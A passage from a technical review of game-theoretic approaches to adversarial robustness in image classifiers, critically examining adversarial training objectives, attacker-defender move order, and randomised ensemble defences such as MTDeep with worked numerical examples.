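Adding hidden layers does not solve the problem. With one hidden ReLU unit (which outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise), and every weight and bias between −½ and ½, the average loss still falls as the output bias moves towards the common label. The bias therefore goes to its limit, and the classifier again misclassifies every input with the rare label, even though these limits again allow a fully robust network. Equal numbers of each label, as in CIFAR-10, would remove this pull on the bias, but minimising the average loss would still conflict with minimising the number of errors.

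The claim would be true if one network had the lowest worst-case loss on every picture, since that network would be optimal under either objective. In practice, lowering the worst-case loss on some pictures usually raises it on others. The 2023 workshop abstract *Mathematical Theory of Adversarial Deep Learning* repeats the claim about optimal adversarial accuracy without this condition.

Game theory is not needed to prove that, for a finite set of N pictures, some network in the class has the highest adversarial accuracy. The number of safe pictures is a whole number between 0 and N, so some network reaches the largest value that occurs. The margin loss was supposed to provide a way to find that network with gradients, which the count does not provide.

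### Different objectives for the two players

Most adversarial training uses cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, as the objective for both players. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this is a poor objective for the attacker. Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classification error, up to a constant factor, so the attacker can increase it without increasing the error.

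They illustrate this with two outputs an attacker might produce. With ten labels, one perturbation could leave the correct label at 11%, one rival at 9% and the other eight at 10% each. The network is still right, but its cross-entropy is 2.21. Another could leave the correct label at 49% and a single rival at 51%, which makes the network wrong with a cross-entropy of only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first perturbation and misses the successful attack.

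This requires at least three labels. With two, cross-entropy rises whenever the margin does, so an attacker who maximises either one finds the same perturbation.

Robey and colleagues give each player its own objective:

minimise over Θ: the average cross-entropy on x + η*

subject to η* maximising, over perturbations within ε and over wrong labels j, (score of j) − (score of the correct label)

The classifier still leads. The attacker's objective is the margin loss, which is exact for this player because the perturbation with the largest margin fools the network if that margin is positive, and otherwise no perturbation within the radius can. This matches the sound first step of Gao and colleagues' lemma. The underlying contest over errors remains zero-sum, but the players' payoffs differ because the classifier needs a smooth substitute for the error count and the attacker doesn't.

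Cross-entropy has an advantage over the margin loss for the classifier because it bounds the error rate. A network that misclassifies an image gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy on that image is at least 0.693. The share of misclassified images therefore cannot exceed the average cross-entropy divided by 0.693. The margin loss gives no such bound, because very negative losses on easy images can offset the losses from any number of errors.

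The small classifier above shows the effect when w and b are limited to the range −10 to 10. With w = 10 and b = −5, the worst-case cross-entropy is 0.127 on every input. Any classifier that misclassifies the rare input has an average worst-case cross-entropy of at least 0.693/3, or 0.231, so the one that minimises cross-entropy must classify both inputs correctly. Minimising the margin loss gives w = b = 10, which still misclassifies every rare input.

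But minimising a bound on errors does not guarantee the fewest errors. If the two networks in the table chose between two labels, their average cross-entropies would be 1.23 for A and 0.60 for B, so cross-entropy would also favour B, the less accurate network. Robey and colleagues write that their formulation preserves guarantees on optimality, but this claim is too strong for a fixed class of networks unless the class contains one that is robust on nearly every picture by a comfortable margin.

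Their attack, BETA, runs a separate gradient search for each wrong label and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. They used it to train ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation radius of 8/255, about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. PGD training, the comparison method, perturbs pictures with repeated small gradient steps on the cross-entropy. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first on clean pictures and then under APGD, a stronger gradient attack that adjusts its own step size. "Best" is the network saved at its peak on held-out pictures, and "last" is the one at the end of training.

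| | Clean, best | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PGD training, 10 steps** | 83.71 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
| **BETA training, 5 steps** | 87.02 | 41.44 | 41.02 |
| **BETA training, 10 steps** | 85.37 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| **BETA training, 20 steps** | 82.11 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

PGD training loses 1.74 points of accuracy under attack between its best and last networks, and nearly 7 points when the test attack is 10-step PGD instead. This decline is called robust overfitting. BETA training hardly declines, and Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting comes from giving the attacker the wrong objective. Results from one type of network on one dataset are weak evidence for a general cause. A defender who saves the best PGD network also gets almost the same accuracy as with ten steps of BETA, and with less computation, because BETA has to search nine times per image when there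 are ten labels.

When used to test trained networks, BETA came within 0.03 to 0.17 points of AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on nine of the strongest CIFAR-10 networks then available. It did so with 30 steps and one start, while AutoAttack used 100 steps and five restarts. APGD-T, an existing attack that also targets one wrong label at a time, matched BETA or did very slightly better on all nine networks with the same 30 steps.

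Robey restated the argument in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). The flaw in the attacker's usual objective is real, but judging by these figures, correcting it affects the later stages of training more than the best robustness reached.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

Robust networks tend to be less accurate on clean images. In the BETA results, increasing the number of attack steps from 5 to 20 raises accuracy under APGD by 3.83 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4.91 points.

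Gao and colleagues derive a trade-off from the game. Write R(Θ) for the average worst-case loss and C(Θ) for the average loss on clean pictures. Let s be the network that minimises R, and t the network that minimises R + λC, where λ is a small positive number. Then

R(s) ≤ R(t)

R(t) + λC(t) ≤ R(s) + λC(s)

because each network is the best under its own objective. Adding the two lines gives C(t) ≤ C(s). Caring about clean pictures therefore never raises the clean loss and never lowers the worst-case loss.

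The proof is correct, but it would work for any two quantities, such as the price of a car and its fuel consumption. Both inequalities also allow equality, so the result can hold even when there is no trade-off. Gao and colleagues add that s has at least as high an adversarial accuracy as t, but this claim relies on Theorem 4.4 and fails with it.

Gao and colleagues' other result has the opposite implication. If the payoff is the number of safe pictures in a finite training set, a slight change in the weights usually doesn't change that number, because margins clearly above or below zero keep their sign. All networks in a small region around an optimal one are then optimal too. Gao and colleagues conclude that there is room to improve clean accuracy within this region without reducing adversarial accuracy.

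This approach was tested on two small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. After adversarial training with the margin loss, the networks were retrained on clean images, with the weights allowed to change by at most 3%.

| | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Network 1, before** | 45.72% | 29.02% |
| **Network 1, after** | 46.83% | 28.96% |
| **Network 2, before** | 72.16% | 40.08% |
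| **Network 2, after** | 75.41% | 40.06% |

The second network gained 3.25 points of clean accuracy (the paper's text has 2.252, apparently a slip) and lost almost no robustness. Gao and colleagues used 50,000 samples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, so the gain may be smaller on new images. They also describe the starting networks as having maximal adversarial accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show this. A network below the maximum may well gain clean accuracy without losing robustness, which would explain the result even if there were no region of equally good optima.

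### Who moves first

Gao and colleagues also compare three orders of play on a finite set of pictures, with the same players, moves and losses in each:

- In game 1, the classifier chooses its weights first and the attacker sees them. The value is the min-max.
- In game 2, the attacker chooses its perturbations first and the classifier sees them. The value is the max-min.
- In game 3, both choose at once and may randomise. The value is that of the mixed Nash equilibrium.

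The classifier's losses in these games satisfy

max-min ≤ mixed value ≤ min-max

In game 3, the classifier could use the network from game 1 with certainty, so its expected loss at equilibrium is no higher than the min-max. The attacker could use the perturbations from game 2 with certainty, so the loss is no lower than the max-min.

The introduction to the paper says that the equilibrium payoffs of games 1, 2 and 3 "decrease successively", which would put game 3 at the bottom. Proposition 6.2 proves the order 1, 3, 2, and the introduction is simply wrong. The paper's own example confirms it. In this version of the example, the classifier picks a row to minimise the number and the attacker picks a column to maximise it:

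| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0 | −0.5 |
| **Row 2** | −1 | 0 |

If the classifier leads (game 1), the attacker can answer either row with 0, so the classifier's loss is 0. If the attacker leads (game 2), the classifier can reach −1 against column 1 and −0.5 against column 2, so the attacker chooses column 2 and the loss is −0.5. If both randomise (game 3), the classifier plays row 1 two thirds of the time and the loss is −1/3. The defender therefore does worst when it has to show a single network first. The next section considers whether choosing a network at random helps.

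In the example, column 2 is the leading attacker's best choice only in the sense that it guarantees −0.5 whatever the classifier does. Against a classifier fixed at row 1, column 1 would be better, giving the attacker 0. Gao and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe the leading attacker's choice in game 2 as the best adversary for every network in the class.

*The Game-Theoretic Symbiosis of Trust and AI in Networked Systems* (Ge and Zhu, 2024) treats adversarial learning as a game in which the attacker leads. The attacker crafts adversarial examples, knowing that the defender will react, and the defender then updates the classifier to limit the damage. Ge and Zhu value this game because it captures attack and defence as an ongoing sequence. Having the attacker move first suits a spam filter that its owner retrains on each week's new spam, or a set of perturbed pictures that the defender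 obtains before training, as in Chivukula and Liu's games.

It fits less well with a network already in use. A network in a car has to label each camera image at once, including perhaps one of a road sign with stickers on it. The attacker has had time to study the network, but the defender cannot retrain it between seeing the sign and labelling it. Min-max describes this situation under the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the attacker knows the weights, which many attackers never see.

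Ge and Zhu cite Brückner and Scheffer's *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011) for their framework. In that paper, the learner leads. The email provider deploys a filter, and the spam sender can take it into account when writing new messages. Ge and Zhu's section on mechanism design also puts the defender first. For a defender who updates every month, the right order of moves depends on which decision the model is meant to inform.

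They also describe a Nash equilibrium of the Stackelberg game as a stable state for the defence. The game in the table above, like the small tree for Chivukula and Liu's games, has no Nash equilibrium unless the players randomise, and their best responses form a cycle. Ge and Zhu warn of such cycles when discussing training that alternates between the players.

### What training reaches

In adversarial training, the attacker and the classifier alternate. For each small batch of pictures, a search finds perturbations against the current weights, and training then updates the weights by one small step that lowers the loss on the perturbed pictures. This update treats the perturbations as fixed, which looks like the error a poisoner makes by ignoring the learner's response.

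In a zero-sum game, the leader can treat the attack as fixed when computing its gradient. At the worst perturbation, no small permitted change can raise the loss further, so the attacker's adjustment to slightly different weights adds nothing to the total gradient. This result, Danskin's theorem, lets the leader learn from one attack at a time while still preparing for an attacker who adapts. The argument does not hold exactly in Robey and colleagues' game, because the attacker maximises the margin while the classifier minimises cross-entropy. Their algorithm still treats the attack as fixed, which may do little harm because many pixel changes are at the limit of ε and stay there when the weights move slightly.

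The theorem assumes that the search has found the worst perturbation, but a gradient search may stop at a less damaging one. Robey and colleagues also trained a network against the fast gradient sign method alone. At the end of training, it classified 94.2% of pictures correctly under that attack, more than the 75.4% it managed on clean pictures, but its accuracy under APGD was 0.00%. Training had made the one-step attack fail without protecting the network from attacks that take more steps, because the follower it trained against did not best-respond.

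As with the perturbations, gradient steps on the weights may stop short of the equilibrium network that Gao and colleagues proved exists. *Mathematical Theory of Adversarial Deep Learning* reports that for certain networks even robust memorisation, which means classifying all training pictures correctly under every perturbation within the radius, is NP-hard. This hardness depends on the network being small. The same abstract reports a construction that achieves optimal robust memorisation in polynomial time, with a number of weights proportional to the number of pictures times the number of values in each. For CIFAR-10 that product is about 154 million. Large networks have that many weights, but a network that has memorised its training pictures may still misclassify new ones.

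There is also no simple way to measure the adversarial accuracy of a large network. An attack can fail on an image even though some other perturbation would succeed, so accuracy under any particular attack is an upper bound on the true figure. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, therefore lists both the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that anyone has found since.

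Its CIFAR-100 table, which covers pictures with 100 possible labels, stood as follows in April 2026:

| | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wide ResNet trained with 50 million synthetic pictures (2023)** | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| **The same network with MeanSparse added (2024)** | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse changes a network's internal signals after training, and it seemed to add 2.1 points of accuracy under AutoAttack. Another attack, which replaces the added operation with a smoother one when computing gradients, then reduced accuracy to 42.25%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse. AutoAttack had not been adapted to the defender's new move, so relying on it was the same mistake as testing a filter only on poison made for a different filter. The leading network dates from 2023, so by this measure there has been no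 progress on CIFAR-100 in three years.

On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 8/255, the most robust network that Robey and colleagues tested in 2023 had 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74% with more computation and better synthetic data. They estimated from the trend that larger networks would level off near 90%, partly because some perturbations within this radius change a picture so much that people misread it too. If they are right, the equilibrium value of the CIFAR-10 game is well below perfect accuracy for any class of networks, and the best networks known in 2024 were about 16 points short of that value.

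## Choosing a network at random before the attack

If a defender deploys only one network, the attacker can study the exact network that will classify the image. In *MTDeep*, Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017) propose training several networks for the same task and drawing one at random to classify each incoming image. The attacker may know all the networks and the probability of drawing each, but not which one will classify a given image. Security engineers call this a moving target defence, and have used it for web applications that switch between software configurations.

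The defender also serves ordinary users, and the networks that resist attack best may not be the most accurate on unaltered images. Sengupta and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which the follower can be one of several types and the leader knows only how likely each type is. Here the follower is a user who is hostile with probability α and legitimate otherwise.

```
Defender ── commits to a probability p for each network
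└── Chance ── draws the type of user
    ├── legitimate (1 − α) ── sends an ordinary image
    │   └── Chance ── draws the network ── payoffs
    └── hostile (α) ── sees the probabilities, chooses an attack
        └── Chance ── draws the network ── payoffs
```

The attacker moves before chance draws the network, so the attack can depend on the probabilities but not on which network is drawn. Sengupta and colleagues call the game repeated because an attacker learns the probabilities by probing the system or watching its traffic, but they solve a single round in which the attacker already knows the probabilities.

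### The defender's problem

Let p(n) be the probability of network n, c(n) its accuracy on ordinary images and a(n, u) its accuracy under attack u, all accuracies in per cent. The defender solves

maximise over p: α · Σₙ p(n) a(n, u*) + (1 − α) · Σₙ p(n) c(n)

subject to u* maximising Σₙ p(n) [100 − a(n, u)] over the attacks u

The second line is the attacker's best response. Its payoff is the fooling rate, the share of images that the network misreads. Sengupta and colleagues give each attack a variable q(u) that is 1 if the attacker chooses it and 0 otherwise, and require

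0 ≤ v − (fooling rate of u) ≤ (1 − q(u)) · M

for every attack, where M is a very large number. The left side makes v at least as large as every fooling rate. For the chosen attack, the right side is zero, so its fooling rate must equal v and no other attack can do better. For the rest, M is so large that the right side has no effect.

An attacker can do as well by choosing a single attack as by randomising. Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games*, prove that every type of attacker has a best response without randomising in a multi-stage version of the game. They also note that Bayesian Stackelberg games are NP-hard to solve in general, although a solver took at most a second to solve one for a web application with more than 300 possible attacks.

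The network game is easier to solve than the general case because every image the attacker gains is one the defender loses, and a legitimate user has only one move. The defender can therefore maximise αv + (1 − α) Σₙ p(n) c(n), where v is now an accuracy that the mixture reaches under every attack. This is a linear program with no binary variables.

### Differential immunity

Randomising can help only if an attack that fools one network fails on another. Sengupta and colleagues measure this with differential immunity. If e(n, u) is the fooling rate of attack u on network n, then

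δ = min over u of [ (maxₙ e(n, u) − minₙ e(n, u) + 1) / (maxₙ e(n, u) + 1) ]

For each attack, the fraction compares the most and least vulnerable networks, and δ is the lowest of these fractions. If an attack fools 88.37% of images on the most vulnerable network and 63.63% on the least vulnerable, its fraction is (24.74 + 1)/89.37, or 0.29. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero.

A high δ is not enough to make randomising worthwhile. Suppose every attack fools network A on 90% of images and network B on 10%. Then δ is 81/91, or 0.89, but the defender should always use B. The benefit of randomising depends on whether different attacks work on different networks, which δ doesn't measure.

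### The game with handwritten digits

Sengupta and colleagues trained three networks on MNIST: a convolutional network (CNN), a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose layers are fully connected, and a hierarchical recurrent network (HRNN), which processes an image as a sequence. They built a fast gradient attack with radius 0.3 for each network and tested each attack on all three. The first three rows of the table give the networks' accuracies in per cent. The rest of the table is calculated from those rows for α = 1, when every user is hostile.

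| | Attack on CNN | Attack on MLP | Attack on HRNN | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CNN** | 11.63 | 47.54 | 74.65 | 11.6 |
| **MLP** | 36.37 | 1.96 | 38.10 | 2.0 |
| **HRNN** | 35.72 | 24.08 | 9.65 | 9.7 |
| **One third each** | 27.9 | 24.5 | 40.8 | 24.5 |
| **Best mixture** | 29.2 | 29.2 | 29.2 | 29.2 |

A defender who commits to one network should expect the attack built for it. The CNN is the best choice, with 11.6%.

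Choosing each of the three networks with probability one third raises the guaranteed accuracy to 24.5%, because any attack is now often used against a network it was not built for. The attacker responds with the attack built for the MLP, which reduces the MLP's accuracy to almost zero. The HRNN does not do very well against it either.

The best mixture uses the CNN 27% of the time, the MLP 6% and the HRNN 67%. Each of the three attacks then reduces accuracy to 29.2%. If one attack reduced it further than the others, the attacker would choose that attack, and the defender could gain by shifting some probability to networks that resist it. The MLP is by far the weakest network on its own, but leaving it out would lower the guaranteed accuracy to 28.7%, because the MLP resists the attack on the CNN slightly better than the HRNN does.

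When all users are hostile, the game is constant-sum, so knowing these probabilities does not help the attacker. If both sides chose in secret, the attacker would use the attack on the CNN 63% of the time, the one on the MLP 22% and the one on the HRNN 15%, and the expected accuracy would still be 29.2%.

A defender who saw the attack before choosing a network could guarantee a score of 36.4%. The defender would use the MLP against the attack on the CNN, scoring 36.37%, and the CNN against the other two attacks, scoring 47.54% and 74.65%, so the attacker would choose the attack on the CNN. Software that identified the attack perfectly would therefore raise the guaranteed score of a defender who already randomises by about 7 points.

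### What legitimate users lose

Sengupta and colleagues report the same comparison as misclassification rates, which are about 70% for the best mixture, 76% for uniform choice and 88.4% for the best single network. On ordinary digits, the CNN scores 99.1%. The mixture for α = 1 scores 98.8% according to their accuracy table, so legitimate users lose very little accuracy.

This makes mixing worthwhile even when attacks are rare. Each unit of probability moved from the CNN to the HRNN gains 24.09 points on attacked images and loses 0.4 points on ordinary ones. The gain outweighs the loss once α exceeds 0.4/24.49, or about 1.6%. Just above that level, the best commitment is 29% CNN and 71% HRNN. Once α reaches about 6%, the mixture also includes the MLP.

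For ImageNet photographs, Sengupta and colleagues used six well-known networks and, for each, a universal perturbation, which is a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image. The best single network, VGG-19, guarantees 22.2% accuracy. The best mixture guarantees about 42%, with 40% of the probability on VGG-19 and the rest on GoogLeNet, ResNet-152 and CaffeNet. Choosing uniformly among the six would guarantee 35.4%, but their plot omits this option. The text gives δ as 0.34, but the printed table gives 0.40.

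Mixing reduces accuracy for legitimate users more here. ResNet-152 classifies 95.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, while the mixture for α = 1 classifies 91.7% correctly. Much of the drop comes from CaffeNet, which is right only 83.6% of the time. By the same calculation as before, a defender should start mixing once about 5.4% of inputs are hostile.

A third experiment used adversarially trained digit networks and added a stronger attack, by Carlini and Wagner, to the attacker's list. According to the paper's text, the mixture misclassifies about 24% of attacked images, compared with 20% for the CNN. An optimal mixture can't do worse than the CNN, because the defender could always use the CNN alone. Uniform choice gives about 23%, so the 24% is probably the error rate for uniform choice. The best mixture in the table is 60% CNN and 40% MLP, with an error rate of 16%. Its advantage over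 the CNN is fragile because Sengupta and colleagues tested the Carlini–Wagner attack on only 20 images, of which the CNN classified 16 correctly and the MLP 18.

### Weak and strong attackers

Quadri (2024), in *Mixed Bayesian Stackelberg Strategies for Robust Adversarial Classifiers*, divides hostile users into weak and strong attackers, who perturb CIFAR-10 images with fewer or more gradient steps. Chance draws the attacker's type, so the hostile branch of the tree splits in two. The defender chooses at random between an ordinary network and one retrained on perturbed images, and must use the same probabilities against both types. Each type sees these probabilities and best-responds.

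Each attacker has two strategies. The "selective" one pays the error rate on perturbed pictures:

R₁ = 1 − A(D')

The "universal" one adds the error rate on ordinary pictures:

R₂ = 2 − [A(D) + A(D')]

A is the network's accuracy, D is the set of ordinary pictures and D' is the set of perturbed ones. Both strategies use the same kind of perturbation and differ only in how the payoff is calculated. In a Kuhn tree, a player chooses moves, not payoffs, so this difference would distinguish two types of attacker. The choice is also trivial, because R₂ exceeds R₁ by 1 − A(D), which is never negative.

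The accuracy of a network called VGG13 falls from 94.24% to 53.41% under the weak attack (one step) and to 14.38% under the strong one (three steps). Retraining on the weakly perturbed pictures raises accuracy on them to about 63%, but lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures to 17.93%. The mixtures have accuracies between 38.05% and 43.81%. Their accuracy rises with the probability that the attacker is weak, but the rise is noticeable only when that probability is above about 60%.

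Quadri concludes that the mixed strategy is the best solution for a defender who does not know the attacker's type. The experiment is a poor test of that claim because the retrained networks are so inaccurate. One of them classifies 10.5% of ordinary pictures correctly, about the same as guessing among ten labels. Adversarial training normally reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures far less. The PGD-trained network in Robey and colleagues' experiments classified 83.71% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and 44.36% under a strong attack, so one well-trained network would probably have made the mixture unnecessary.

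### One perturbation against every network

The guarantee of 29.2% holds only for the three attacks in the table, each built for one network. An attacker who knows all the networks and their probabilities can instead search, for each image, for the perturbation with the best chance of success:

maximise over x̄ within ε of x: the sum of p(n) over the networks n that misread x̄

With three networks, there are eight possible sets of fooled networks. The attacker wants the set with the highest total probability among those that a permitted perturbation can fool. Against the best digit mixture, fooling the HRNN alone succeeds 67% of the time, while fooling both other networks succeeds 33%.

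*Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (2020) analyses a related problem in which the attacker may also randomise. An optimal randomised attack needs only a bounded number of perturbations, but the problem is NP-hard. This hardness slows the attacker and also makes it difficult for the defender to prove that a mixture is safe.

Two networks, each drawn half the time, are enough to show when randomising helps against this attacker. Every image belongs to one of four groups, and the table gives the probability of an error under the best attack:

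| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only network 1 can be fooled** | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| **Only network 2 can be fooled** | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| **Either can, but no perturbation fools both** | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| **One perturbation fools both** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mixture beats both networks only in the third row. Its overall error rate is lower than either network's if the third row's share of the images is larger than the difference between the shares of the first two rows. Suppose the rows contain 20%, 10%, 15% and 30% of the images, and no attack works on the rest. The error rate is then 65% for network 1, 55% for network 2 and 52.5% for the mixture. If the third row shrank to 5% and the fourth grew to 40%, the error rates of the two networks would stay the same, but the mixture's would rise to 57.5% and the defender would do better with network 2.

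MTDeep's accuracies cannot be used to distinguish the third row from the fourth, because they measure how often an attack built for one network happens to fool another. An attacker who aims at both will succeed more often. Adding such an attack to the digit game could lower the guarantee but not raise it. If, for illustration, a joint attack left the CNN at 20% accuracy, the MLP at 5% and the HRNN at 12%, the published mixture's guaranteed accuracy would fall from 29.2% to 13.8%. A defender who knew of the attack could raise that to 17.9% by using the CNN 74% of the time and the HRNN otherwise. No mixture could guarantee more than 20%, the CNN's accuracy against the joint attack.

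*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proves that a randomised ensemble is never worse under attack than its worst member. Averaging the networks' outputs into one fixed answer has no such guarantee, and the paper gives an example of two linear classifiers whose average is worse under attack than either one.

### Why a mixture can beat any single network

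*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) considers a defender who is not limited to a list of networks. There are two labels, and the attacker may alter any input by up to ε but receives a penalty λ, between 0 and 1, for each input altered. The penalty might represent queries or the risk of detection.

The paper first proves that this game has no Nash equilibrium without randomisation. The attacker pushes inputs that lie near the decision boundary to the other side. The classifier's best response is to change the labels it assigns in that region, which makes a different attack optimal. The paper concludes that no deterministic defence can withstand every attack. A defender who moves first may still have a best deterministic network, because a Stackelberg equilibrium can exist where no Nash equilibrium does.

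They prove in their second theorem that a mixture can outperform any deterministic classifier h₁. The mixture uses h₁ with a probability w close to 1, and otherwise uses h₂, the best response to the optimal attack on h₁. Near the boundary of h₁, the two classifiers give opposite answers. An attacker would have to move an input there further than ε to make both wrong, so an attack can fool only one of them at a time.

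Before the change, an attack near the boundary earned 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty for attacking. Against the mixture, crossing the boundary succeeds only with probability w, so the attack earns w − λ. But h₂ has weak points of its own, and an attack that fools only h₂ succeeds with probability 1 − w. The defender must keep this probability below λ so that such attacks are not worth the penalty. The defender therefore gains 1 − w, which is less than λ, on each input near the boundary, and the guaranteed improvement is tiny when the penalty is tiny.

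A toy example in the paper shows how the gain can be larger. An attacker can fool the original classifier on 8 points. Adversarial training protects 5 of them but exposes 4 others, leaving 7 vulnerable points. Switching between two classifiers with equal probability makes 6 of the original attacks work half the time and leaves the other 2 fully effective. It also exposes 3 new points half the time, so the attacker fools the classifier on an average of 3 + 2 + 1.5 = 6.5 points.

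Pinot and colleagues then built such a mixture from two networks. They trained the first adversarially, and the second on perturbations that fooled the first. The mixture uses the first network 80% of the time and the second 20%. The attack, an adaptive version of PGD, uses these probabilities to target the pair's expected output.

| | Clean accuracy | Under adaptive PGD |
|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, adversarial training** | 83% | 42% |
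| **CIFAR-10, mixture** | 80% | 55% |
| **CIFAR-100, adversarial training** | 58% | 26% |
| **CIFAR-100, mixture** | 56% | 40% |

The 55% accuracy is too high for the adaptive attack to be a best response. An attacker could ignore the second network and use the ordinary attack on the first, which would reduce that network's accuracy to 42% if it is as robust as the adversarially trained network in the table. Even if the second network made no mistakes, the mixture's accuracy would then be 0.8 × 42 + 0.2 × 100 = 53.6%, which is lower than the 55% under the adaptive attack.

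An attack on the average can fail even when either network alone would be easy to fool. If the change that fools one network makes the other more confident in the correct label, their gradients partly cancel and the search stalls. In 2022, Hassan Dbouk and Naresh Shanbhag showed that adaptive PGD overestimates the robustness of randomised ensembles for this reason. Using an attack designed for these ensembles, they found them more vulnerable than ordinary adversarially trained networks. Their result removes most of the reason to believe the 13-point gain.

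### When a fixed classifier does as well

Pinot and colleagues left open whether the game has an equilibrium when both sides randomise. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proves that approximate equilibria always exist in this case, so the value of the game is the same whichever side moves first.

Lucas Gnecco Heredia and colleagues showed in 2023 that, with two labels, for every randomised classifier there is a deterministic one at least as robust, so the defender may not need to randomise. Their proof uses g(x), the probability that the randomised classifier outputs label 1 for input x. For each threshold t between 0 and 1, it defines a deterministic classifier that outputs label 1 whenever g(x) is above t.

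For an input whose correct label is 1, let m be the lowest value of g that an attacker can reach within ε. The randomised classifier errs with probability 1 − m. The fixed classifier with threshold t errs if t is at least m, which is true for a fraction 1 − m of thresholds. The same argument holds for label 2. Averaged over thresholds, the fixed classifiers therefore have the same error rate as the randomised one, so at least one of them does as well or better.

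With two networks drawn equally often, the thresholds produce two rules. The first answers "label 1" if either network does, and the second only if both do. If an attacker can fool either network on an image with label 1, but not both at once, the first rule is always right about that image, the second is always wrong, and the mixture is right half the time. For such an image with label 2, the second rule is always right and the first always wrong. Over the whole set of images, one of the two rules does at least as well as the mixture.

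This does not contradict the second theorem of Pinot and colleagues, because their attacker incurs a penalty for each altered input. An attack that succeeds with a probability below λ is not worth making. Only a randomised classifier can give an attack a low but nonzero probability of success, because every attack on a fixed classifier either succeeds or fails with certainty. Without the penalty, randomising over given networks can still beat each of them, but so can a suitable fixed rule for combining them.

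A fixed classifier also has the practical advantage of always giving the same input the same label. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a simple way to get one, which is to draw the random settings several times in advance, keep them, and let the resulting classifiers vote. The vote is more accurate than a single draw on inputs that most draws label correctly. On the attacked digits in MTDeep, where the average accuracy is 29%, a vote might well do worse. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) nonetheless counts randomised classifiers and equilibrium models among the important alternatives to purely deterministic attack models.

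### A longer list of attacks

The largest recent study of this kind uses a finite payoff table, as MTDeep does, but with much stronger attacks and defences. In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues (2025) used eight defences for CIFAR-10, including random image transformations, adversarial training and unusual types of network. They attacked each defence separately and used two methods to attack each pair jointly, which gives 8 + 2 × 28 = 64 attacks. A linear program then finds the defender's probabilities. The defender can also draw several networks at once and let them vote.

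Attacks often failed to transfer between different kinds of defence. Two adversarially trained networks correctly classified more than 99% of the images made to fool one of the random transformation defences. Attacks transferred much better between closely related defences. That same random transformation defence correctly classified only 18.6% of the images made to fool a version with more transformations.

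The best single network, trained adversarially with extra images from a diffusion model, resisted 70% of attacks on CIFAR-10. The best mixture resisted 18 percentage points more on CIFAR-10 and 27 more on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs with 200 labels. These gains, reported in the paper's abstract, come from a version that may reject an image as suspicious when the vote is tied. Rejecting an attack counts as a successful defence, but accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images falls by 7.2 points.

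Most of the gain on Tiny-ImageNet comes from letting the mixture decline to label an image. Mahmood and colleagues score each defence by averaging its clean accuracy and robustness. The best single network scores 47.25%, the best mixture that must always give a label scores 49.30%, and the best mixture that can decline scores 56.60%. Declining is practical for systems that can ask for a second photograph or a human opinion, but often not for a car approaching a road sign.

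The attacker in those tests chose one attack for all images. When it could choose the most effective attack for each image, the rejecting mixture's score fell from 88.55% to 76% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.60% to 46.75% on Tiny-ImageNet. On Tiny-ImageNet, uniform choice with four voters scored 38.05% and beat every optimised mixture without rejection. Mahmood and colleagues did not include single networks in this comparison, so it does not show that mixing beats the best single network.

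Their list also has no attack against the whole mixture. They report that the joint attack does not scale well beyond two defences, and that attacking larger groups would take too many runs. Their test of a detector on Tiny-ImageNet shows how much a missing attack can matter. The detector correctly classified or rejected 83% of the images from the first joint attack, but none from a version redesigned to make the networks agree on the same wrong label.

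### Attackers who can only send queries

Randomising has a different use against an attacker who does not have the networks. In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) turn one classifier into many weaker ones, each trained on a different subset of the input's features, and let a random few answer each query. They choose the features by adding two scores, one for how much accuracy drops when they shuffle a feature's values and one for how little accuracy changes when they add slight noise to the feature. Their attacker starts from a malicious input, such as a fraudulent payment, and sees only whether the system flags each variation of it.

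Such an attacker can find the decision boundary by repeated halving. Starting with one input that the system flags and one that it passes, the attacker tests the midpoint and keeps the half that contains the boundary. Random answers near the boundary will sometimes send this search into the wrong half, so Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues measure their defence by the number of queries an attack takes. They report a significant improvement on synthetic data.

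The attacker can respond by sending each input several times. If the random classifiers flag an input 70% of the time, nine repetitions reveal the more common answer with a probability of about 90%. The defence multiplies the number of queries the attacker needs, which helps if the operator limits queries, charges for them, or notices when somebody sends hundreds of nearly identical inputs.

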